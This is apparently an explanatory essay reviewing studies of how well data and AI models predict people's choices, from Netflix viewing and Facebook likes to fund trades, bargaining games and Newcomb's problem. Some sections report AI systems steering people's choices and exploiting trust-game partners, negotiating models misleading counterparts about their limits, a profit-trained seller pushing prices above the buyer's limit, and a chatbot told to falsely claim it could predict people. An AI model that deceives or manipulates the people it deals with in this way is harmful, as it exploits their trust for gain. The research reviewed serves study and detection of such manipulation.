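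The last figure depends partly on how the team built their model, which multiplies the odds of watching a given title by the same factor for everyone. If the factor is three, a 1% chance of watching rises to about 3%, and a 10% chance rises to 25%. To check the model, they ran an experiment that made some categories of title more prominent for about a million users at a time. The predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

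Nearly half of the difference, then, comes from the recommendation. The system then learns from viewing that it partly caused, and a user who is never shown documentaries leaves no evidence of whether they would have watched one. Some users also choose what to click based on what they expect the system to show them next. These problems are tolerable for a platform because it needs to predict only what people will do on its own screens, where it controls the options. A buyer of the same records would find it harder to predict choices made elsewhere.

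Personal data added less than one might expect. By one estimate, Netflix viewing would fall by 12% if the service showed everyone the most popular titles instead of personalized recommendations, and by 16% if it showed random titles.

### What Facebook likes revealed

Much of the public worry about this kind of data comes from two studies of Facebook. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how, in 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel took a table showing which of 55,000 things each user had "liked", condensed it to 100 numbers per user, and used those numbers to predict personal traits. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that, for more than 58,000 users, the likes predicted sexuality, ethnicity and political attitudes in over 80% of cases, and personality with correlations between 0.29 and 0.43.

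*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) reported a correlation of 0.56 between people's personalities and estimates based on their Facebook likes, in a study of 86,220 volunteers. These estimates were more accurate than those made by the people's Facebook friends.

Later work made more modest claims. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Marengo and Settanni, 2018) combined the results of many studies and found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between digital footprints and personality traits. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits* (2020) concluded that predictions from Facebook data were moderately accurate at best and unsuitable for assessing individuals.

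Income is more obviously useful to know in a negotiation than personality. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of up to 0.43 between 2,623 Americans' incomes and predictions from their likes and posts. On the bell-curve conversion used earlier for the economic games, predictions this accurate would identify the richer of two people 64% of the time. Adding demographic facts raised the correlation to 0.49, which converts to 66%.

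Even when a person's traits are known, their choices can be hard to predict. Park and colleagues' simulations predicted personality fairly well but were little use for predicting choices in the economic games.

### What people click and what they want

Even a perfect prediction of someone's clicks would not show what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a website to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the guest had eaten nearly all the salad instead, refilling the bowl would probably have been right.

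Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open an app and wants to see a certain number of items. But after each item, there is some chance that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next, even if the reflective self has had enough. The researchers count only the reflective self's benefit as the user's real benefit.

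In an example with made-up numbers, each item the reflective self wants is worth 2, any further item is worth nothing, and the time spent on each item would be worth 1 elsewhere. Each wanted item then brings a net gain of 1, and each unwanted item a net loss of 1.

| | Chance that an item hooks the user | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Average session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original app | 50% | 5 | 1 | 6 items | 4 |
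| More gripping items | 80% | 5 | 4 | 9 items | 1 |
| Even more gripping items | 90% | 5 | 9 | 14 items | −4 |
| More items worth seeing | 50% | 8 | 1 | 9 items | 7 |

The second and fourth versions have the same average session of nine items, but users get seven times as much out of the fourth. A company that tracked only session length couldn't tell which it had built. If it kept making the items more gripping, sessions would get longer until the reflective self saw that opening the app was a mistake and quit. The paper's main point is that this can happen even to a company that cares only about its users' welfare, if it treats behaviour as proof of preference.

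An opponent usually needs to predict only what someone will do, not what they want. If a buyer will agree to pay £329,000 in a panic, the seller profits even if the buyer regrets it for years. But the seller does need to know whether the buyer will decide on impulse or after reflection. A record of late-night purchases may be a good guide to what someone will do with a countdown clock on the screen, but not to what they will do after a week's thought and a talk with a solicitor. Anyone who can predict impulses therefore has a reason to hurry the other side. The other side's wants matter more when the deal has to last, because a partner or employee who regrets it can leave.

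### Fund managers' trades

The largest study of predictable trading, *Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026), covers professionals, who have good reason to think carefully about their trades. It tests whether the trades of 1,706 actively managed American share funds between 1990 and 2023 could be predicted.

The funds' disclosures show how many shares of each company they held at the end of each quarter. For each position, the model predicted whether the fund would increase it, reduce it or leave it alone in the next quarter. Changes of less than 1% counted as leaving it alone. The inputs included the fund's size, returns and cash flows, the position's history, facts about the company, what similar funds were doing, and interest rates. The researchers used a long short-term memory network, a design from 1997 that carries information forward through a sequence. They trained it on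 five years of a fund's record and tested it on the following two, then moved both periods forward by a quarter and repeated this.

The model was right 71% of the time on average. A naive baseline that always predicted the fund's most common action in the training period was right 52% of the time. The model scored below 50% for 11% of managers, compared with 44% for the baseline. The model's accuracy was fairly steady over the three decades.

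"71% of trades" is a generous description, because leaving a position alone counts as one of the three actions. *Discussion of Mimicking Finance* (Reuter, 2025), a set of conference slides by a finance professor at Boston College, includes several comments on the paper from AI tools. Two comments from ChatGPT were about how much of the accuracy came from quarters with no trading, and whether a network designed for long sequences suits sparse quarterly data. Reuter thought the second was fair. According to another tool, the paper uses "precision" and "accuracy" interchangeably, though they are different measures when there are three possible answers.

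The 71% also excludes a fund's choice of new companies to invest in, which outsiders might most like to predict, because Cohen and colleagues scored the model only on shares that the fund had held throughout the previous eight quarters. Reuter points out that predicting the direction of a trade is only a first step towards predicting its size and timing. Someone hoping to buy ahead of a fund would want to know whether it will buy a thousand shares or a million, and in which week.

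#### Who was easier to predict

Managers were easier to predict if they had been in the job longer, ran more funds or ran more styles of fund. They were harder to predict if they had more of their own money in the fund, faced more competitors or worked in a larger team. Funds that traded a lot were harder to predict, and so were a fund's largest holdings. Shares in stable companies with high payouts were easier to predict than shares in companies that spent heavily on research or had surprising earnings.

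Most of these findings fit the idea that people become predictable when they are settled or busy, and less so when they have a lot at stake, but some of the effects are small. Reuter calculates that a typical difference in managers' ownership is associated with a difference of about 2 percentage points in predictability, and a typical difference in team size with 0.4 points. These figures are probably too high, because they use differences between all funds, while the paper's estimates come from changes within each fund. The published coefficients for fund size and cash flows imply effects in the hundreds or thousands, which is impossible for a share of correct predictions, so the units must differ from those stated.

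### Whether being predictable costs money

Cohen and colleagues then compared returns. They ranked funds by how well the model had predicted them and followed the top and bottom fifths for a year. They also split each fund's shares into those the model had predicted correctly and those it had not, and ranked shares by how predictable their holders had been.

| What they compared | Least predictable | Most predictable | Gap |
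|---|---|---|---|
| Funds, relative to similar funds | +0.36% | −0.42% | 0.79 points |
| Shares within each fund | 7.98% | 7.07% | 0.91 points |
| Shares across all funds | 8.71% | 4.47% | 4.24 points |

The gap in returns between more and less predictable funds is about as large as the average management fee in the sample, 0.78% a year. It hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for standard investment risks, and more predictable funds still had lower returns when the researchers accounted for how much each fund's holdings differed from its benchmark index.

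The gap of 4.24 points is a difference in the shares' returns, regardless of whether managers were buying or selling them, so it does not measure what managers earned from their unpredictable trades. If a fund unexpectedly sold a share that then went up, the fund missed the gain, but the rise still counts towards the unpredictable group's return.

Predictability could lower returns directly. Traders who foresaw a large purchase could buy the shares first and sell them to the fund at a higher price, much as the seller of the flat would hold out for £329,000. Cohen and colleagues raise a milder version, in which markets learn a predictable strategy and prices adjust before the fund can profit. They don't show that anyone traded this way. Trading ahead of a fund should push prices up before it buys, leaving lower returns afterwards, and down before it sells, leaving higher ones. Their comparison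 of shares can't settle the question because it combines these opposite effects. Analysing purchases and sales separately would be a useful test.

Cohen and colleagues base their theory on the idea that predictable trades are routine work. In their model, skilled managers put more effort into original analysis, which earns better returns and is harder to predict. On this account, predictability results from low effort, and a manager would gain nothing by trading erratically to become harder to predict.

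Reuter isn't convinced that unpredictable trades reflect effort, and suggests that the type of portfolio or investors' behaviour might explain the results. For instance, when investors keep moving money in and out, a fund has to make trades it otherwise wouldn't, and these could be both predictable and costly. The evidence on this is mixed. Cohen and colleagues found that funds receiving more money were harder to predict, but a fund's net inflow in a quarter doesn't measure how much its flows vary. Reuter's slides also include a broader objection from ChatGPT, that nothing in the paper rules out reverse causality or a third factor.

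Routine work seems the more likely explanation, because long tenure, many funds and a small personal stake all suggest it. The study is good evidence that predictable managers did worse, but weak evidence that they did so because someone predicted them.

Managers could still lose pay if their trades are predictable. In the theory, investors at first see only how much a manager trades, so a mediocre manager can look busy and earn as much as a skilled one. Once investors can subtract the predictable part of the trading, they pay only for the rest. Cohen told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that it becomes very hard to justify active-management fees for decisions an algorithm can anticipate. This overstates the case a little, since anticipating a decision is easier than making it. Reuter jokes about being able to predict Cohen's presentation style and publishing success without being able to replicate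 either.

It is also unclear how much employers would learn. Reuter notes that fund companies already have private data on why their managers trade and how the trades turn out, and expects AI mostly to narrow the gap between what the companies know and what academics or competitors can work out. The paper has no data on individual managers' pay, so whether less predictable managers earn more remains untested.

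### Records compared with self-reports

Records of behaviour avoid one of the main weaknesses of interviews, because a card statement shows what someone spent, whatever they say about their habits. The records also capture choices with real stakes, such as a fund manager's trades.

A record usually doesn't show what the person would have chosen on other terms. If someone buys a coffee for £4, the most they would have paid could be £4, £4.10 or £7. A shop can find that limit by trying different prices, but someone who only has the records can't. An interviewer can ask the buyer, although the answer may be unreliable.

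The other difficulty is that these records cover rare decisions poorly. Burakov's results show that a model can anticipate something a person has never done before, but only because many other clients had already done it. There are far fewer examples of people selling a company or settling a lawsuit, and the details of each case matter more. An interviewer can ask about these decisions directly.

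A seller could estimate what the buyer of the flat can afford from bank records, which show income, savings and debts. The records would be much less help in predicting whether a buyer who can afford £330,000 will walk away at £320,000, because most people buy a home only a few times in their lives and their earlier refusals don't appear on a bank statement.

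## Prediction used in bargaining and repeated games

A few days of bargaining over the flat give the seller a record of the buyer's offers and refusals, and of everything the buyer has said about them. Several teams have tested how well language models predict a person's next move from this kind of record, and another team let a machine act on its predictions.

### What people say and what they do

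People often say what they will do next when they bargain, but they may be lying. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how much weight language models give to such statements. It used records of 42 students at a Chinese university, who each played five games of six rounds, for a total of 1,260 rounds.

The students always played against GPT-4o, which was prompted to show a different personality in each game. In each round, the student and GPT-4o could chat before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each scored 2. If only one defected, that player scored 3 and the other scored nothing. If both defected, neither scored.

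The students cooperated in 64.5% of rounds, but they often broke promises to cooperate. In the four games used to test predictions, 96% of their statements about the coming move were promises to cooperate, and they defected after 28% of those promises. Nearly half of all defections came straight after such a promise.

Eight open-weight models then predicted each move from the records. On the ranking score used earlier for bank clients, where guessing scores 0.5, the models scored 0.80 with only both players' past moves, 0.70 with only the conversations, and 0.79 with moves and conversations together. Adding the conversations therefore didn't improve the overall score, but it greatly changed which predictions were wrong. This can be seen in the rounds where students had stated their next move.

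| Rounds with a stated move | Accuracy from past moves in the game | Accuracy with this round's conversation added |
|---|---|---|
| All 646 | 73% | 74% |
| The 470 in which the student kept their word | 76% | 95% |
| The 176 in which the student broke it | 65% | 17% |

Someone who believed every statement would have been right in 470 of the 646 rounds, or 73%. With the conversation included, the models did barely better than that. (In this game, an opponent facing a defector scores nothing either way, so foreseeing the defection would only let it deny the other player their 3 points. In most real deals, trusting a false promise costs more.)

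The models overestimated students' honesty most when students announced a move they had not yet made in that game. Students did this in only 53 rounds, so the figures are rough. From past moves alone, the models predicted that students would keep their word 13% of the time. Adding the conversation raised the prediction to 69%, but students kept their word 40% of the time.

This error could be expensive. Suppose a sales agent can offer a discount that earns £200 if the customer keeps a promise to order again and loses £300 otherwise. The discount is worth offering only if the customer is more than 60% likely to keep the promise. An agent that trusted the 69% estimate would expect to make £45 on average but would actually lose £100. An agent that ignored the conversation would correctly refuse the discount.

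Zhang and colleagues corrected most of this error by giving the models a list of what the student had said and then done in each earlier round. The 69% estimate fell to 40%, which matched the students' behaviour. For students who had already broken their word in the game, the list lowered the predicted chance of cooperation from 60% to 40%, but they cooperated only 29% of the time. Any company that deals repeatedly with the same customer could keep a list like this, so bluffing may work much less well after the first few times.

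The models also greatly underestimated how much students' behaviour varied with the opponent. Students cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with the agreeable version of GPT-4o and 54.5% with the extraverted one, while the models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%. A profile of how someone treats one business partner may therefore not predict well how they will treat another.

These predictors were fairly small models with their reasoning switched off, but stronger models seem to have the same weakness. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*, Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann gave GPT-5 and human forecasters the same transcripts of conversations that people had before playing three standard laboratory games. The human forecasters earned money for correct predictions. GPT-5 was more accurate, but almost all of its lead came from correctly predicting cooperation. Both struggled to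 predict defection.

Such a lead could partly reflect a greater willingness to believe people, since always predicting cooperation is fairly accurate when most players cooperate. Human observers are credulous too. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Houser in which people could tell promises from empty talk but overestimated how often players kept their promises, and couldn't reliably tell which ones they would break. So a buyer who bluffs about a price limit still has a good chance of going undetected, at least by someone with no record of the buyer's earlier bluffs.

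### Why chatbots misread long negotiations

Binz and colleagues found that chatbots predict human choices less well than the base models they come from. The gap can be very large in bargaining. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their aligned versions, which companies had trained further to give answers that people approve of. The models had to predict 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of repeated game.

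| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a split of a sum that may lose value each round | 1,788 | 75 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who profits even from bad products | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, refuse it or go to another trader | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
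| Matrix games | Which of two moves to make, over ten rounds | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

The table leaves out pairs where neither model predicted people even moderately well or where either model often failed to give a valid answer. The base models' lead held across ten wordings of the prompt, including ones that told the model to be selfish or to follow its gut feeling.

In the first round of a game, however, the aligned models did better, by 61 pairs to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, the base models did better, by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 respectively. The aligned models also did better on the 2,416 one-shot games from Zhu and colleagues, by 57 pairs to 14, and on choices between simple lotteries, by 62 to 28.

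Shapira and colleagues suggest that training a model to give approved answers shifts its predictions towards what people ought to do. Those predictions are accurate enough for an isolated decision, but after several rounds people are also reacting to how the other side has treated them, and they may retaliate or bluff in ways that nobody would recommend. The switch after the first round fits this explanation well, although the researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms are possible. In the flat sale, this suggests that an ordinary chatbot may predict a buyer's response to the first offer fairly well but do poorly by the fifth.

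Even the better models were far from reliable, as no model's predictions reached a correlation of 0.5 with people's decisions in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.45, while its aligned version scored −0.03. The aligned version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored −0.36, which means it tended to predict agreement where people refused.

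A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in people's decisions. Some of that must come from the offers, since almost anyone is more likely to accept a good offer than a bad one. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how well a model could find one person's acceptance threshold. The models were all open-weight, with at most 72 billion parameters. Larger ones may well do better, but the base versions of the leading commercial chatbots aren't public.

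A company without records of people bargaining could still build a predictor. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* reports that predictors trained on persuasion games generated by language models predicted human choices better than predictors trained on games with real people. Generated data can teach a model how people in general react to a seller's track record, but it contains nothing about a particular buyer.

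### When a machine acts on its predictions

These models only made predictions. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a system that also used its predictions to steer people's choices.

The researchers recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions, or used existing records, and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice. They then trained a second program, called the adversary, to get a chosen result from simulated people whose choices came from the first network, because practising on real people would have taken far too long. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

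In the first experiment, 157 people chose repeatedly between two squares, and some choices earned them a cent. The adversary controlled when each square would pay and was designed to make people favour one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it could use its predictions to time them so that people tended to find the rewards on the target and miss those on the other square. People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

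The adversary needed a good model of how people learn. In simulations based on human data, it steered 76% of choices to the target, compared with 58% for an adversary trained against a standard model of learning.

The second experiment used much less information. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could choose only the order of the symbols and had no information about the person taking part. The 139 people who saw its order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. Information about how people in general behave was enough to increase errors by nearly a quarter.

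The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send some to the AI. The amount sent was tripled, and the AI decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the AI to earn as much as it could and another to make the two sides' earnings as equal as possible.

The profit-seeking version played 209 people and earned significantly more than the fair version or a partner that returned random amounts. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair version played 155 people and left the smallest gap of the three between the two sides' earnings. Researchers could therefore use the same model of human behaviour to exploit people or to treat them fairly, depending on the goal they set.

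CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, quoted him as saying that the implications were "potentially quite staggering", although the research was theoretical. The experiments are good evidence that a machine can use predictions to steer people, but weaker evidence that it can make them much worse off. Someone who doesn't care which of two squares they press loses nothing by favouring one of them. The first experiment measured how often people chose the target, not what they earned, and rewarding people for choosing the target served the adversary's objective.

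The trust game measured earnings, but it compared the AI with a partner that repaid at random, which is easy to beat. A person with no predictive model might earn as much as the AI by repaying generously for seven rounds and then keeping everything. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the AI's profit came from prediction. The stakes were also tiny, since a player who never sent anything would have kept 200 units, or $2.

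#### Detecting the steering

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) returned to the first two tasks and proposed a way to detect this kind of steering. It used a network with only four hidden units, small enough that the researchers could work out where a person's preference would settle if the same choice and outcome kept repeating. For example, they could work out what someone would eventually do if they kept choosing one square and never got a reward.

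Normally, that person's preference would settle at −0.24 on the study's scale, slightly against the square. Under the adversary, it settled at +1.11, clearly in favour. If these figures are the log-odds of choosing the square, the person would choose it about 44% of the time normally and 75% of the time under the adversary. The adversary had therefore changed how people responded to failure, not only nudged them one choice at a time.

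The proposed audit would calculate this settling point for each user of a service from a log of their behaviour, then flag users whose figure had drifted outside the normal range. An auditor wouldn't need to see the company's algorithm, but the company would usually have to hand over the logs. A flag could also have an innocent cause, such as an app redesign that changed users' habits. The evidence so far comes from laboratory tasks with two options, whereas an online shop may offer millions.

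George and colleagues also report that people's behaviour before the steering predicted how susceptible they were to it, with a correlation of −0.60, and that 36% of people resisted. If they measured susceptibility as the change from a person's starting point, part of the correlation is automatic, because people who start low have more room to rise. The reported slope of −0.86 is close to −1, the slope expected if people's preferences afterwards were unrelated to their preferences before. If the finding holds up, a company could use the same test to choose whom to steer.

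### Knowing more and gaining less

The steering experiments trained a machine to use its predictions. Without such training, even accurate information about the other side may not bring in much money.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 Americans traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a secret value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. If one player valued a blue chip at 20 cents and another at 90, moving it from the first to the second created 70 cents for them to share. The players played two games, with nine proposals in each, and kept what they gained in one of them.

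The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups of AI traders. One kind, called Bayesian agents, worked out the other players' values from the trades they accepted and refused. For instance, if another player refused to give up a blue chip for 60 cents' worth of green chips, the agents ruled out any value for blue below 60 cents. The agents then proposed the trade with the highest expected profit.

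| Traders | Share of the largest possible total gain |
|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

The language models saw the same history of proposals as the Bayesian agents but benefited much less from it. Prompting them to compare several proposals before choosing one didn't help much. GPT-4o earned about as much as people but traded differently, often offering more chips than it asked for. Both language models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

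Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so no person traded with an AI. The Bayesian agents assumed that others would accept any trade that left them better off. This was true of other Bayesian agents, but people in the study sometimes turned down profitable trades. People also tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, while the Bayesian agents usually asked for more than they gave. People who care about fairness would probably reject many of the agents' proposals, just as they would reject the low offers of a proposer who relied on a hyper-rational digital twin. The table shows only each group's total gain, so it can't show whether a well-informed trader would profit at the others' expense.

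In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested this more directly, in bargains much like the one over the flat. Two copies of the same language model, one as buyer and one as seller, haggled over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. Each had a price limit, and in some trials only one of them knew the other's limit. In each round, both sent a message and named a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint between the two. If they hadn't agreed after six rounds, both got nothing.

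In all five models tested, the side that knew the other's limit got the smaller share, although according to standard theory it should get most of the gain.

| Model | Informed seller's share of the gain | Informed buyer's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

When both sides knew both limits, they split the gain fairly evenly. When only one side knew both, the uninformed side tended to start with an ambitious price, and the informed side moved towards it. The informed side also tended to mislead the other about its own limit, but gained little by doing so. Similarly, a chatbot selling the flat could know that the buyer would pay £330,000 and still settle for less after a confident opening offer of £300,000.

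This weakness may not last, because training can remove it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its profit as a buyer that knew the seller's limit. Its share of the gain rose by 34 to 37 percentage points, depending on the training method. When neither side knew the other's limit, the same training raised its share by only 10 to 14 points, so most of the improvement seems to have come from using the information. The trained buyer also became less honest. When the researchers trained a seller instead, one version pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

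Since no people took part, the study can't show how much a person would lose to an informed AI. A person might hold out less firmly than a model that opens with a high price, or might walk away more readily. The study does show that knowing someone's limit and bargaining well are separate skills. A company with good predictions and a financial reason to use them could train an AI to bargain well.

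Better models of how people think might add to the advantage. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used trial records from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. They trained small language models to persuade a simulated court as prosecutors. They trained some only on courts that weighed evidence perfectly, and others also on courts with biases known from research on people, such as giving new evidence too little weight. The second group shifted the court's beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than the first, even when GPT-5-mini played the court. The gain was modest, and the targets were again models rather than people.

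### The missing experiment

No study of bargaining or repeated play has yet combined a prediction about a named person, stakes that matter to that person and an opponent that acts on the prediction. Dezfouli and colleagues came closest in two of their experiments, where the adversary adapted to each person's choices during play, but the participants were anonymous and played for cents. Park and colleagues had detailed interviews with the people they simulated and paid real bonuses in their economic games, but the predictions were poor and no opponent used them.

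The experiment would be simple to design. Researchers could pay people to bargain over sums they cared about, predict each person's limit from an interview or bank records, and give the prediction to a random half of the opponents, who could be people or trained AI negotiators. The difference in what participants took home, counting failed deals, would measure how much it cost them when their opponent had the prediction.

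## How people act when they believe an AI has predicted them

In the bargaining experiments so far, any advantage came from what the predictor knew. But people's choices may also depend on what they think the predictor knows, and they can be wrong about that. A seller with no prediction might gain by convincing the buyer that a computer has already predicted what the buyer will do.

### A sure dollar and a closed box

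The clearest test of how people act when they believe an AI has predicted them uses Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A player can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already predicted the choice. It put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

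In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) had people play a version of Newcomb's problem for small amounts of real money. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice, that its prediction had determined what was in Box B, and that nothing they did now could change the contents. They didn't say how accurate the AI was.

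| | AI predicted Box B only | AI predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Person takes both boxes** | $4 | $1 |
| **Person takes Box B only** | $3 | $0 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only Box B, whatever the AI predicted. Someone who reasons causally considers only the effects of the choice and therefore takes both. Someone who reasons evidentially treats the choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability p, a person who takes only Box B can expect 3p dollars, and a person who takes both can expect 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars. Taking only Box B therefore has the higher expected payoff when p is above two thirds. At 90% accuracy, for example, it is $2.70, compared with $1.30 for taking both. Philosophers have argued for decades about which kind of reasoning is right, and Naito and Shirado accept that giving up the dollar can be rational.

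| Study | What supposedly determined Box B | Gave up the sure $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people | A spinning wheel | 26% |
| | An AI | 41% |
| 601 people | A random device | 15.3% |
| | An AI | 45% |
| | An AI that had just interviewed them | 42% |

Naito and Shirado pooled the two studies and found that the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with a supposed AI predictor. In the interview, a chatbot asked each person about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, and was instructed to end by claiming to know what they would do next. The interview made no difference, so calling the predictor an AI seems to have been enough to produce the effect.

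No AI predicted anything in these studies. In the smaller one, the program put $3 in Box B for everyone in the AI group, so each person who left Box A lost a dollar. Across both studies, about 43% of people in the AI groups left Box A, which makes the average loss 43 cents per person in those groups. Naito and Shirado report the loss as 10.7% to 42.9% of earnings, because 43 cents is 10.7% of the $4 available when Box B is full and 42.9% of the $1 available when it is empty.

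Belief in the AI explains only part of this loss, since about 18% of people in the random groups also gave up the dollar for no good reason. That belief accounts for roughly 25 cents of the loss, or 6% to 25% of earnings. If a real predictor had been right 90% of the time, people who took only Box B would have earned more on average than people who took both.

It is less clear that most of them were reasoning evidentially. Before they learned the result, people in the larger study's AI groups estimated that the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time, which is below the two-thirds threshold. At 62%, even evidential reasoning favors taking both boxes, which is worth $2.14 on average, compared with $1.86 for taking only Box B. Individual estimates varied, but they were similar between people who took one box and people who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that the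 two groups differed in how closely they linked their actual choice to the one they had expected to make.

Some participants instead said they expected the AI to think them cautious, so they took only Box B to surprise it. This is a mistake, because if the AI expected them to take both boxes, Box B was empty. People who liked taking risks were also more likely to give up the guaranteed dollar. Perhaps some saw a choice between a safe dollar and a gamble on three dollars, and overlooked that taking both boxes would also give them whatever was in Box B.

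#### When the predictions keep failing

Another of Naito and Shirado's studies had 201 people play five rounds and see the result after each one. For about half of them, the AI always predicted both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The share who took only Box B fell over time but was still 30.6% in the last round, twice the 15.3% found with a random device. (The comparison is imperfect, because people with the random device played only once.)

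As people stopped choosing only the empty box, the AI's fixed prediction came true more often. Its overall accuracy, which includes the people for whom it always predicted Box B only, rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds. An observer might have concluded that the AI was learning about the players, even though its prediction for each person never changed.

#### Turning down a job interview

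The remaining study is the closest to bargaining, although its choices were hypothetical. Naito and Shirado gave 303 people three scenarios. In one, a company has interviewed a job candidate and has already decided whether to make an offer. It makes an offer only if it predicts that the candidate won't interview elsewhere. An equally attractive company then invites the candidate to interview.

Across the three scenarios, people chose to give something up 10.6% of the time when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when human experts had. A candidate who turns down the second interview loses the chance of a rival offer, which is often their best bargaining tool. An employer could therefore benefit from announcing an AI prediction system, whether or not it worked.

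### Defying a prediction

Participants in the box experiments had to choose without seeing the prediction. People who do see one can try to prove it wrong, as Scriven argued. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) tested whether people would do this in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, using a dictator game with 754 people in Britain and the United States. Each had 200 points, worth £2, to divide with a stranger. The researchers expected some defiance because people like to think of themselves as free, and going against a prediction can help them feel free.

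The researchers trained a model on about 15,700 earlier decisions. It used facts such as age, income and religion to predict whether a person would give at most a quarter of the points, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. The model was right 61.7% of the time. Always guessing the middle band would have done better, since about 70% of the earlier decisions fell there. Participants were told only that the model was 85.1% better than random guessing, which is true but makes it sound somewhat better than it was.

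People who saw no prediction gave away 35.8% of their points on average, and people who saw one gave 31.5%. But those who saw a prediction didn't stray significantly further outside the predicted band. Among people whose prediction turned out to be right, average giving fell from 46.8% to 41.4% when the prediction was shown. People seem to have taken the prediction as permission to give less, rather than defying it. Someone told that they will give between 51 and 100 points can give 51 and still be as generous as predicted. Gorny and colleagues found that seeing a prediction didn't significantly change people's views of what others gave or what was appropriate.

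The prediction can't be the whole explanation, because some people gave less without seeing one to defy. Gorny and colleagues told one group that a human expert had tried the tool, found it unhelpful and decided not to show them its prediction. These people gave about 29% on average, the least of any group, though not significantly less than people who saw a prediction.

The best evidence of defiance comes from people who scored high on a test of reactance, the tendency to push back when one's freedom seems threatened. When they were shown a prediction, their giving fell almost four percentage points further below the predicted range than that of similar people who saw none. The analysis was exploratory, and because giving less also meant keeping more, defiance is hard to separate from self-interest.

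A 1975 experiment by Hannah and colleagues, which Gorny and colleagues describe, avoided that problem. People chose between pairs of card designs after hearing that a personality test had predicted their choices. They went against the predictions more often if they believed the test was moderately or highly accurate than if they believed it was poor. Only taste was at stake, so people lost nothing by defying the predictions, and Scriven's condition was easy to meet.

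### Changing what a system learns

People can also influence a prediction in advance by changing the behaviour that a system learns from. In the ultimatum game, a responder who can influence the prediction should appear very hard to please. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested what people do when they have this chance. Each of 213 participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from other people and half from an AI. About half the participants knew that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session.

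These people rejected more offers of $3 or less than the others did, but responded to higher offers in much the same way. Participants received only 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them at most 15 cents. In a second experiment, people behaved the same way even when only others would face the AI. The team's *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports five experiments with similar results. People who had trained an AI also kept behaving this way in a later session, after learning that their answers no longer trained anything.

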